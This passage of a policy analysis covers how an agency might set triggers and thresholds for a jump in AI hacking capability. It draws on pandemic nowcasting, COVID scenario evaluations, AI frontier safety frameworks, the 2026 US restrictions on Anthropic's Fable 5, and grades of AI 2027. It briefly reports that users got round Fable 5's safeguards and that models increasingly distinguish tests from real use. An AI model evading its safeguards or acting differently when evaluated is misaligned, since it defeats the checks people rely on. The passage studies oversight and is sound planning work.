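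Such lists of useful measures don't show how to divide a limited budget. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a more definite strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND. They worry that an all-out race to AGI, driven by the belief that the winner will gain a lasting advantage, could lead to conflict. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and try to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many long-term options as possible. It would not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

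During the Cold War, a country whose missiles could survive a first strike did not have to launch them on a warning that might be false. Resilience reduces the pressure to act early in the same way. It is less clear whether resilience would be enough against a very large jump in AI capability, because defences that can absorb a modest advance may fail against a much greater one.

The agency can apply the idea by helping hospitals keep running on paper records during an attack. If this reduced the harm from 5 million to 2 million a month, the staged plan would still be cheapest, and its expected cost would fall from 34.8 million to 29 million. The agency should therefore be willing to pay up to 5.8 million for the improvement. It would also need a good forecast less, because the value of knowing the date in advance would fall from 10.7 million to 7.3 million.

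## Setting triggers and noticing that the jump has happened

Under the staged plan, the agency pays for contracts and a small team now and completes its repair service only after a jump, so the plan depends on someone noticing the jump. Each month without the service causes 5 million dollars in damage. If the agency notices six months late, the plan costs 93 million instead of 63 million in every branch with a jump. At a 20 per cent yearly chance of a jump, its expected cost rises from 34.8 million to 49.5 million.

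That is more than the 48.8 million calculated for waiting, but an agency that had prepared nothing would probably notice just as late. With the same six-month delay, waiting would cost 63.4 million. The expected cost of full preparation stays at 40.9 million however late the agency notices, so the staged plan is cheaper than full preparation only if the agency notices within about two and a half months.

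### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that starts a prepared action or a review. Its designer has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what result sets off the trigger, what happens next and when the trigger expires. The agency might choose the following.

| Part | The agency's choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of the practice networks that the best AI system available to outsiders can break into without human help |
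| Threshold | Five months of progress ahead of the old trend |
| Who measures | An outside testing team, within a week of each major release |
| Action | The director orders completion of the repair service within two weeks, or records a reason not to |
| Lapse | When the service is complete, when a system breaks into nearly all the networks, or after two years unless renewed |

The agency should keep the old trend fixed, because if it refitted the trend after every test, a run of high scores would pull the line upwards and hide the change. The lapse conditions matter because tests eventually stop being useful, as ExploitBench already has.

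In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers set out a general method of this kind for water management, where nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, called its adaptation tipping point. Suppose a dike is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. That might happen in 2060 or in 2100, but the tipping point is the same either way.

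The planners then map the measures that could come next and choose a trigger that leaves time to carry them out. If a higher dike takes 20 years to build and the sea could rise by a centimetre a year, they should start building after a rise of 30 centimetres. They can choose the trigger without knowing the date, as long as they have a reasonable upper limit on how fast the sea could rise.

### How long a change takes to show

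Suppose scores on the practice networks move in line with Epoch AI's index, where the old trend is 14 points a year. If the pace doubles to 28, the best score pulls ahead of the old trend by 14 points a year and passes an alarm line set 6 points above the trend after about 5 months (12 × 6/14). A measure started at that point with a nine-month lead time, such as training more engineers, takes effect about 14 months after the pace doubles.

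This assumes continuous testing and an instant decision. More generally, for an alarm line *A* points above the trend, the number of months from the switch until the measure takes effect is

12*A*/(*v*₂ − *v*₁) + *t* + *d* + *L*,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the old and new pace in points a year, *t* is the wait for the next test result, *d* is the time spent deciding and *L* is the lead time.

The danger also builds slowly after a slope change. A doubled pace takes a year to meet the agency's definition of a jump. Completing the repair service takes four months, so it would be ready about nine months after the change, with three months to spare. The extra engineers would be two months late. To have them ready in time, the agency would have to lower its alarm line to 3.5 points.

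A level jump of 14 points shows up in the first measurement, but the danger begins at the same time. The repair service is then at least four months late and the engineers at least nine, however low the agency sets the threshold. The Dutch method works for sea level because the sea does not rise 50 centimetres overnight. A trigger can often replace early preparation for a slope change, but after a level jump it can only prevent further delay.

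How often to test depends on how much it is worth to notice a jump sooner. On average, a level jump goes unnoticed for six weeks with quarterly tests and two weeks with monthly tests. Noticing it a month earlier is worth 5 million dollars if a jump comes, or 2.4 million after allowing for the 49 per cent chance of one within three years. Monthly testing adds 24 rounds over that time, so it is worthwhile if a round costs less than about 100,000 dollars. Sarma and colleagues likewise consider annual assessments too slow if major advances could come in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several imperfect indicators at once.

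### False alarms and where to set the line

A low alarm line catches a change sooner but is also more likely to be crossed by chance. Suppose the agency tests every quarter and ordinary variation around the trend has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is close to the spread implied by Epoch's range for the next record in November 2026. The last column of the table assumes a 20 per cent yearly chance of a 14-point level jump.

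| Alarm line above the trend | Time for a doubled pace to reach it | Chance of a false alarm in three years without a jump | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.6 months | 87% | 27% |
| 6 points | 5.1 months | 24% | 72% |
| 9 points | 7.7 months | 2% | 98% |

The figures are based on the assumption that each test is independent. In practice a record stands until another system beats it, so one unusually good model could keep the score above the line for several tests in a row. The agency would then have fewer separate false alarms, but each would last longer and look more convincing.

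With the line at 6 points, 28 per cent of alarms are false. The agency could spend a month retesting before it orders completion, but that month costs 5 million if the jump is real. An alarm has a 72 per cent chance of being real, so the expected cost of retesting is 3.6 million.

Ordering completion after a false alarm wastes 25 million if no jump follows, but saves 20 million if one comes later. With two years of the plan left, the chance of a later jump is 36 per cent, so a false alarm leads to an average loss of 8.8 million. The alarm has a 28 per cent chance of being false, which makes the expected loss 2.5 million, and the agency should order completion at once. With only six months left, the expected loss rises to about 5.8 million, and the agency should retest first.

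A rule that is right early in the plan can therefore be wrong near its end, which is another reason to give a trigger an expiry date. The result also depends on the assumed yearly chance of a jump. An agency that thought a jump very unlikely would have more reason to doubt the test.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar choice for governments as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A government can make the choice easier by responding in stages. The first alarm might trigger a retest and calls to contractors, which cost little, and only a second alarm would commit the 25 million.

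### How epidemiologists track a new variant

Epidemiologists have far more practice at noticing a sudden change. Laboratories sequence the virus from a small share of positive tests and sort the sequences into clades, or branches of the virus's family tree. Modellers then estimate how fast a new clade is spreading relative to the others. If its share of infections is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and a constant growth advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor each week. A clade with a 1 per cent share has odds of 1 to 99. If the odds double every week, it reaches half of all infections after log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 weeks.

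Since October 2024, modelling teams have made these estimates together for each American state. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) assesses the first season. A nowcast is an estimate of the present, and here it also covers the previous month and the next ten days. Under a fixed rule, the organisers choose the nine most common clades among those that made up at least 1 per cent of American sequences in any of the last three full weeks.

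Clade 25A joined the list on 5 February 2025 and was dominant by the beginning of March, so the rule gave about four weeks' notice. Before February, laboratories had either classified its sequences under another clade or found too few to qualify. The organisers don't ask anyone to predict new clades, because their emergence depends too much on chance, so even with thousands of sequences the system detects new variants only after they appear.

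The newest data are the least reliable. Only 9.8 per cent of the days that the nowcasts covered had any sequences when the teams made their estimates. On 19 February, the available data for the country outside California showed 25A rising from below 25 per cent to 50 per cent in the latest week. Sequences that arrived later showed a much more gradual rise. A trigger based on the speed of the increase would have given a false alarm, even though the variant was taking over.

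MacArthur and colleagues compared five models with a simple baseline that pools all American sequences and gives every state the same answer. Outside California, no model clearly beat it. Two models built only for California did slightly better than the baseline there, probably because their teams received more sequences, and sooner. In the three states the researchers examined closely, the models tended to do worse early in 25A's rise, when a warning would have been most useful. The baseline has done worse since then, so its success may not last.

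This is a reason for the agency to pay for more tests, and faster ones, before it pays for cleverer analysis. It should also treat the first result from a new AI system as provisional, since a single model is a very small sample.

Sometimes even quick detection isn't enough. The World Health Organization learned of Omicron on 24 November 2021, and Scotland found its first cases around 29 November. Omicron's mutations made one part of a common test fail, so Scottish laboratories could count probable cases without waiting for sequencing.

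*Modelling plausible scenarios for the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant from early-stage surveillance* (Banks, Colman and colleagues, 2022) used the data available by 11 December 2021. The team simulated twelve combinations of transmissibility, vaccine escape and restrictions, and kept the two that best matched the observed cases. They then raised the variant's transmission rate until simulated growth matched real growth. On this estimate, Omicron spread more than five times as readily as Delta.

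Banks and colleagues also simulated the further restrictions that the Scottish government was considering for after Christmas. In the model, restrictions starting on 27 December had little effect even if they cut transmission to 40 per cent of its earlier level, because Omicron spread too easily and infections would probably already have peaked. The restrictions came only four weeks after the first Scottish cases, which is fast for a government. But if infections double every three days, for example, they grow more than 600-fold in four weeks.

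Banks and colleagues tried the severe restrictions only on the late date, so the study doesn't show how much an earlier start would have helped. It does show that good surveillance can't make up for a slow response. The agency gains as much by completing its repair service a month faster as by noticing the jump a month sooner, and completing the service faster may be easier to arrange.

### Automatic action or a review

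AI developers use triggers called if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. People who disagree about when such an ability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

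The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives an example close to the agency's concern. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development.

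Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such measures remain voluntary. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Acting before there is proof of danger brings safeguards forward but causes more false alarms. It does not protect against a test that misses the ability altogether, which has become more likely as models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

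Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, people argue about its significance when a system crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

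They do recommend concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The second trigger is open to dispute, even though it includes a number, because the share of research automated depends on how one counts tasks. OpenAI's agents look close to that threshold on research tasks of two to four hours, but further from it on longer ones. A company that would have to slow down after crossing the threshold has an incentive to count tasks in a way that keeps it below.

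The same incentive is the best argument for binding commitments. The people in charge may be under commercial or political pressure when a threshold is crossed, and an earlier promise makes it harder for them to explain the result away. Binding commitments can also prevent delay. If the agency's managers spent three months debating what a high score meant, the staged plan would lose its advantage over full preparation, even if the testers had noticed the jump immediately.

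How automatic a response should be depends mainly on how hard it is to reverse. The agency can make retesting fully automatic. It can make completing the service the default and require the director to give written reasons for stopping it, so that indecision does not cause delay. A trigger that would shut down a widely used AI system needs more human judgement, because a false alarm would disrupt many people who had no part in the decision.

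### The American restrictions of 2026

The US government restricted several advanced AI models in 2026, so it is possible to see what triggered a real response and how long it took. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. By 17 April, the White House chief of staff was planning to discuss the model with Anthropic's chief executive (Associated Press, 2026). On 6 May, a senior economic adviser confirmed that officials were studying a vetting system for such models, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

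*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June, has several parts of a well-designed trigger. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for designating a "covered frontier model", and it made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for the designation. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

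Ten days later, before the test was due, the government acted. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the constrained public version of Mythos, on 9 June. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive warned the White House on Thursday, 11 June, that users could get round the model's safeguards. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On Friday at 5.21 pm, the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

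The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was prompted by a report about safeguards, not a measured rise in capability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which it says other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision for resting on no formal testing or agreed threshold. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026).

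A failure of safeguards can be a legitimate trigger. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the model might pose the kind of risk that would lead a government to intervene in other technologies. The agency's indicator would count such a failure as a jump if it gave outsiders much stronger hacking abilities than they had before. But the agency would first run the bypassed model on its practice networks and compare the result with what attackers could already do. By Anthropic's account, that comparison would have shown no jump.

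The order also had no public condition for ending. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter stops more harmless requests during routine programming.

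Officials also delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the government the model's abilities before the limited launch on 26 June. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the government approved a broad launch on 8 July. Officials may have relied on measurements of the model, but they published no threshold that it had crossed.

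| Response | What prompted it | Threshold set beforehand | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Mythos's hacking abilities | None | At least 46 days to the order, and 106 to the deadline for a threshold |
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | None | About one day from the warning |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A preview for the government | None made public | In place at launch, eased after 12 days |

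Only the executive order clearly followed a change in capability, and even then the developer discovered the change and announced it. The government reacted much faster to the safeguard report because it used powers it already had and skipped the testing. Restricting access can gain time, but nineteen days is less than a sixth of the four months the agency needs to complete its service.

Officials reportedly finished the new framework in early August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, discussed which models it might cover. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train models to pass, but there is less reason to keep the whole rule secret. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the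 government will review their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, such as developers who decline to take part or reviews too short to find the danger.

Early access could still help the agency more than a faster public test would. The order calls for officials to make security tools, and covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities. If government testers had a model for the full 30 days and warned the agency on the first day, the agency could start completing its service a month before even the trusted partners had the model. After a level jump, hospitals would then go without the service for about three months instead of four.

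## Checking the scenarios against what happened

A conditional projection can miss because the assumptions were wrong or because the model was wrong about their consequences. Suppose a jump comes while the agency is following its staged plan. The agency had projected damage of 30 million dollars: 10 million that no service could prevent, and 5 million for each of the four months needed to complete the repair service. The actual damage is 46 million. The agency noticed the jump a month late and took five months to complete the service, so hospitals went without it for six months.

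With the correct figure of six months, the agency's model gives 40 million, so the wrong assumption about time accounts for 10 million of the 16 million error. The other 6 million is there because the model underestimated monthly harm. Faster testing and better contracts would reduce the timing error, but only a better estimate of monthly harm would reduce the rest.

The two errors can also cancel out. If the damage had been 30 million after six months without the service, the original projection would have looked exactly right, even though the model overstated the harm by 10 million.

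### Separating the assumptions from the model

Howerton and colleagues evaluated the first fourteen public rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. To test the models fairly, they needed scenarios whose assumptions had come true, so they looked for "plausible scenario-weeks", weeks in which a given scenario's assumptions stayed close to reality.

They first dropped every week after an unanticipated variant had passed 50 per cent of national infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants best matched later data. This left about 31 per cent of all scenario-weeks.

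They also checked whether the assumptions bracketed the truth, meaning that the true value on an axis fell between its low and high levels. If one scenario assumed that 70 per cent of people would get vaccinated and another assumed 80 per cent, a true figure of 76 per cent would count as a success. Data existed to check 19 of the 28 axes, and 14 of those succeeded.

All five failures concerned how many people would get vaccinated. Most later estimates of the transmissibility and severity of known variants, and of how fast immunity fades, fell within the Hub's ranges. The Hub's designers were better at judging a virus that laboratories had already studied than what people would do.

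Unanticipated variants were the biggest problem for the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's scenarios. Such variants disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds, an average of 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection period. Delta alone cut four rounds short. The Hub also took five weeks on average, and sometimes ten, to publish projections after finalizing the scenarios. Omicron arrived during that interval in Round 10, so the Hub cancelled the release.

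A set of scenarios that lasts 16 weeks would be out of date long before the agency's repair service was ready. Jumps in AI capability probably come less often than new COVID-19 variants did in 2021, so the agency's scenarios may last longer. But the agency should still know how quickly it could redo them.

### Scoring an interval

The simplest score for a probabilistic projection is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. A modeller's 95 per cent intervals should contain 95 per cent of outcomes. But coverage has no penalty for wide intervals, so a modeller can always raise it by making them too wide to be useful.

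The weighted interval score penalises both width and misses. Take an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

The weighted version combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the median. With one interval, a median *m* and an outcome *o*, it is

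(½|*o* − *m*| + (α/2) × interval score) / 1.5.

Lower scores are better. Suppose two analysts project how many hospitals attackers will break into each month. Both give a median of 20, but one gives an 80 per cent interval of 15 to 25 and the other 5 to 35. Attackers then break into 22 hospitals in one month and 40 in the next.

| 80 per cent interval | Score when the outcome is 22 | Score when the outcome is 40 | Average |
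|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | 1.3 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| 5 to 35 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 7.3 |

Both analysts have 50 per cent coverage, since each interval contains 22 and misses 40. The narrow interval scores better in the ordinary month, but the wide one scores better overall because it misses the surprising 40 by less.

In the plausible scenario-weeks, the 95 per cent intervals of the Hub's ensemble, its combined projection, contained about 79 per cent of outcomes, while a typical single model's intervals contained only about 40 per cent. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the ensemble's intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to contain 95 per cent of outcomes, and the single model's nearly four times as wide. An AI planner who relies on one analyst's model risks using intervals that are similarly too narrow.

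The ensemble did better because it preserved disagreement. It averages probabilities, as the mixture of the agency's branches does, but the Hub first drops the highest and lowest values. The ensemble ranked in the top three in 39 of 42 comparisons.

Howerton and colleagues also compared it with a projection that held current levels constant and with forecasts made four weeks ahead. Its scores were 39 to 58 per cent better than those of the constant projection, but worse than those of the four-week forecasts by about 40 per cent for admissions and 100 per cent for deaths. The forecasters had an advantage because their data was usually much newer, and the gap shows how much accuracy a planner gives up by looking months ahead.

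The ensemble was weakest when infections were about to rise. Howerton and colleagues classed each two-week change as an increase, a decrease or roughly flat. The ensemble's median identified 43 per cent of all changes correctly, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses, but it identified only 24 per cent of increases. This is partly because the combined median is flat when models predict peaks in different weeks, the same effect that misled the islanders in the fable.

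The projection's 95th percentile gave more warning than its median. It caught 46 per cent of increases, but an increase followed only 38 per cent of its warnings, compared with 45 per cent of the median's. The higher share of false alarms is probably worth accepting for an organisation that has to prepare for surges.

### Known variants and hypothetical ones

Projections were sometimes poor even when the assumptions about a variant were good. In Rounds 6 and 7, the range of transmissibility assumed for Delta included the actual value, yet the ensemble missed the timing and size of the wave and scored worse than in any other period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes: vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in severity and in the time between one infection and the next, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

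The agency could make the same mistake. Its branches assume that AI systems move twelve months ahead of the trend on the practice networks. Even if that figure is right, the agency can't use it to predict how many criminals will use the new systems or how quickly hospitals will update their software.

The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better. The scenarios in Rounds 11 and 12 bracketed the variant's transmissibility and severity, and the projections followed the weekly course of the wave closely for three months. They even beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. The designers had early data from South Africa, where the variant was already spreading. Howerton and colleagues are not sure that this explains the success, because the wave was also easier to predict than most. Omicron evaded immunity so well that differences in immunity mattered less, and people's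 behaviour stayed fairly stable.

Round 13, the first with a purely hypothetical variant, did poorly on every measure. This may have been because the models differed on exactly how immunity would fade and there were few infections to calibrate them on, rather than because of the variant. Rounds 14 to 16 did well on the standard scores. Their projections correctly showed further waves and their rough size, but were less accurate about timing.

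This is somewhat encouraging for anyone planning around a hypothetical jump in AI capability. But such jumps have far fewer precedents than variants had by late 2022, so planners are likely to get the size wrong as well as the date.

The Omicron rounds suggest that projections improve most once a jump has happened somewhere but has not yet reached everyone. For the agency, that period might begin when a developer gives a few partners early access to a new system. Five weeks would be too slow then, so the agency should have its model and analysts ready so it can enter the first test results and publish new projections within days.

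### Assumptions that nobody can check

Howerton and colleagues found no good data on how well people complied with social distancing, or on how far new variants evaded immunity after the first Omicron wave. Where they could not check an assumption, they treated every scenario as realistic, so the projections from Rounds 13 to 16 counted as valid throughout, whatever variants appeared. A stricter count would leave those rounds out, which gives seven disrupted rounds out of ten.

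Choosing the best-fitting scenario afterwards also makes scenario planners look more accurate than they are. If four scenarios each had an independent 50 per cent chance of containing the outcome, at least one would contain it 94 per cent of the time. A forecaster who makes a single prediction doesn't have this advantage. Howerton and colleagues limited it by choosing scenarios based on their assumptions rather than their results, but they acknowledge that the choice could still "tip the scales".

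They also tested whether the scenarios with the best assumptions gave the best projections. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. A cleaner method, which they recommend but did not use, is to rerun the models with the assumptions that turned out to be true. The agency described at the start of this section did this when it entered six months instead of four in its model.

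Dropping the weeks after a surprise makes sense for testing a model, but planners care most about those weeks. If a jump comes in month 10, it matches none of the agency's switch dates, but the agency can still compare the first month after the real jump with the first month after the jump in a branch, and so on. It should record the error in the date separately.

Other questions have no answer even in principle, because only one branch happens. If the repair service is working when the jump comes, nobody will see what the attacks would have done without it. The agency could get a rough idea by comparing the hospitals its engineers reach first with those they reach last, provided it doesn't send engineers to the worst-hit hospitals first.

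A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Even three years without a jump would favour a yearly chance of 5 per cent over one of 20 per cent by only 1.7 to 1. The agency will learn more about its forecasters by asking them to predict the practice-network score every quarter.

### AI 2027, graded three times

Most AI scenarios come with a disclaimer that they are not predictions. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* with predictive accuracy as their stated goal, so it is fair to grade the scenario. They have graded it themselves, and their results have changed.

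*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event set 21 months after the scenario's publication would happen after about 32 months (21/0.65). Coding automation would move from the start of 2027 to the end of that year, and superintelligence from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group delayed both dates by up to about another year.

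In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because they had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those predictions was much too high. The story had AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

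In August, AI's contribution to the speed of research was among the measures furthest behind schedule. By 10 November, less than three months later, METR had investigated Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues put a closely related measure five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, the average grade had hidden the quantity that matters most for a jump. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a reason to expect such reversals: when growth feeds on itself, small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates.

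A scenario's apparent accuracy also depends on the measure. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months, but it underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

AI 2027 now looks far too fast on the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. A central path from its underlying forecasting model reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours, about a twentieth of that, was on track. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also wide for real work. He finds that the tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implied.

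A single figure for pace treats the whole scenario as unfolding slightly more slowly than predicted. That works when most quantities lag by a similar amount. When revenue is ahead of the scenario and task length is far behind, it is better to report them separately.

### Errors of date, sequence and size

Kokotajlo wrote his earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the period it covers has now passed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though the post's writer also worked on AI 2027. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the predictions with Kokotajlo, who thinks he was somewhat lucky to get so many of the years right.

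The table sorts some of the misses from both stories by type.

| Story | Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 2026 Looks Like | The United States and China clash over chip restrictions in 2024 | It happened in 2022 | Date |
| What 2026 Looks Like | Language models learn to play games such as Diplomacy, which produces capable agents in 2025 | A good Diplomacy player came in 2022, and agents came in 2025 from training on maths, coding and web research | Sequence |
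| What 2026 Looks Like | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots in 2026 | Billions do, by Kokotajlo's count | Size |
| What 2026 Looks Like | AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | No such split | The event did not happen |
| AI 2027 | An AI company is worth 500 billion dollars in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October 2025 | Date |
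| AI 2027 | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months | Size |
| AI 2027 | China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Date, or the event will not happen |

These errors would have harmed planners in different ways. Someone who needed a year to prepare for chip restrictions and trusted the 2024 date would have started too late. An error of sequence can mean that a planner's trigger for acting never comes in time. Anyone waiting for language models to master games before preparing for AI agents would have had no warning, because the agents were developed in a different way. An error of size leads people to make the wrong preparations, as when a government plans for one dominant developer and finds several with similar systems.

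The last row shows why it is hard to grade a scenario halfway through, because an event that is late looks exactly like one that will never happen. *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has been examined more carefully than most. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to keep excusing a late prediction.

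Readers can grade a scenario only if it is detailed, even though detail makes it less likely to come true. Lifland accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo believes his 2021 predictions overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but he gave too few numbers for anyone to judge by how much.

The British government's scenarios are even harder to grade. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) contains five futures, with names such as AI Disappoints and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. They describe 2030, so they can't be fully checked for another four years, but the office rewrote all of them in a 2026 update. Even in the slowest of the new futures, AI writes nearly all computer code, which suggests that the bottom of the plausible range has risen.

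Some scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* match 2026 better than others. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" features capable but narrow systems, whereas the leading systems of 2026 are general. In "Knife Edge", systems with high general ability are rapidly becoming part of the economy and daily life. That already describes much of 2026, although only about a quarter of British firms use AI.

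Officials should be careful about calling this a success, because almost any outcome would partly confirm the scenarios. The 2026 report says the real future will contain elements of every scenario, and neither set gives probabilities. The delay before publication is a clearer fault. The first report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. Those fifteen months matter because AI was improving quickly. In the 23 months from March 2024 to February 2026, the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours, by METR's measure.

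### Do scenario sets improve decisions?

A projection's accuracy doesn't determine how much it helps. The Hub's Delta rounds scored worst, but they gave warning of a probable rise in infections while many Americans thought the pandemic was ending. Scenarios matter to a planner to the extent that they lead people to act differently than they would have otherwise.

The best-documented case is the American booster campaign of 2022. Howerton and colleagues report that Rounds 14 and 15 directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from that September. This is better evidence than most scenario planners have, because it links specific projections to a decision. But many of the people reporting it also ran the Hub, and nobody knows what officials would have recommended without the projections. In the projections, the wider campaign prevented more illness with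 or without a new variant, so officials might well have chosen it anyway.

The assumptions about booster uptake were also unreliable. In Round 15, actual coverage fell within the assumed range in only 9 of the 24 weeks that Howerton and colleagues checked. In Round 16, both assumed levels were too high. Officials therefore could not count on the projected number of hospital admissions prevented. The recommendation may still have been right, since boosters can be worth recommending even if fewer people take them than assumed.

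The agency's own case will be easier to judge if its director writes down what she would do without the scenarios before she reads them. Suppose she would have waited, and the scenarios persuade her to choose the staged plan. At a 20 per cent yearly chance of a jump, that change lowers the expected cost by 14 million dollars. If she would have chosen the staged plan anyway, the scenarios had no value for this decision, however accurate they were.

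The outcome is a poor guide to whether she chose well. If no jump comes within three years, an auditor will see 8 million dollars spent on a first stage that nobody used. But the chance of that was 51 per cent from the start, and the plan was still the cheapest on average.

Evidence from other fields that scenario planning works is thin. Runge and colleagues cite an influential book that faulted the method for lacking such evidence, and a more recent review that found the evidence growing but the field still fragmented. In controlled experiments Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. In a 2013 controlled experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, scenario planning made management students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently.

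Wider ranges would have helped the Hub's modellers, most of whom were overconfident. But a classroom exercise measures students' judgement over an hour or two, so it can't show whether an organisation spends its money better over several years. Companies that use scenarios may also be better managed in other ways, so comparing their profits with other companies' would not show whether the scenarios helped.

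The agency could test whether varying the jump date helps. It could randomly assign hospital managers to read either its four branches or a single story in which the jump comes in month 18, then ask each manager when to start a measure that takes a year. A computer could simulate thousands of jump dates using the agency's assumed hazard rate and calculate how well each answer would do on average. If the managers who read four branches did no better, the agency could stop writing them.
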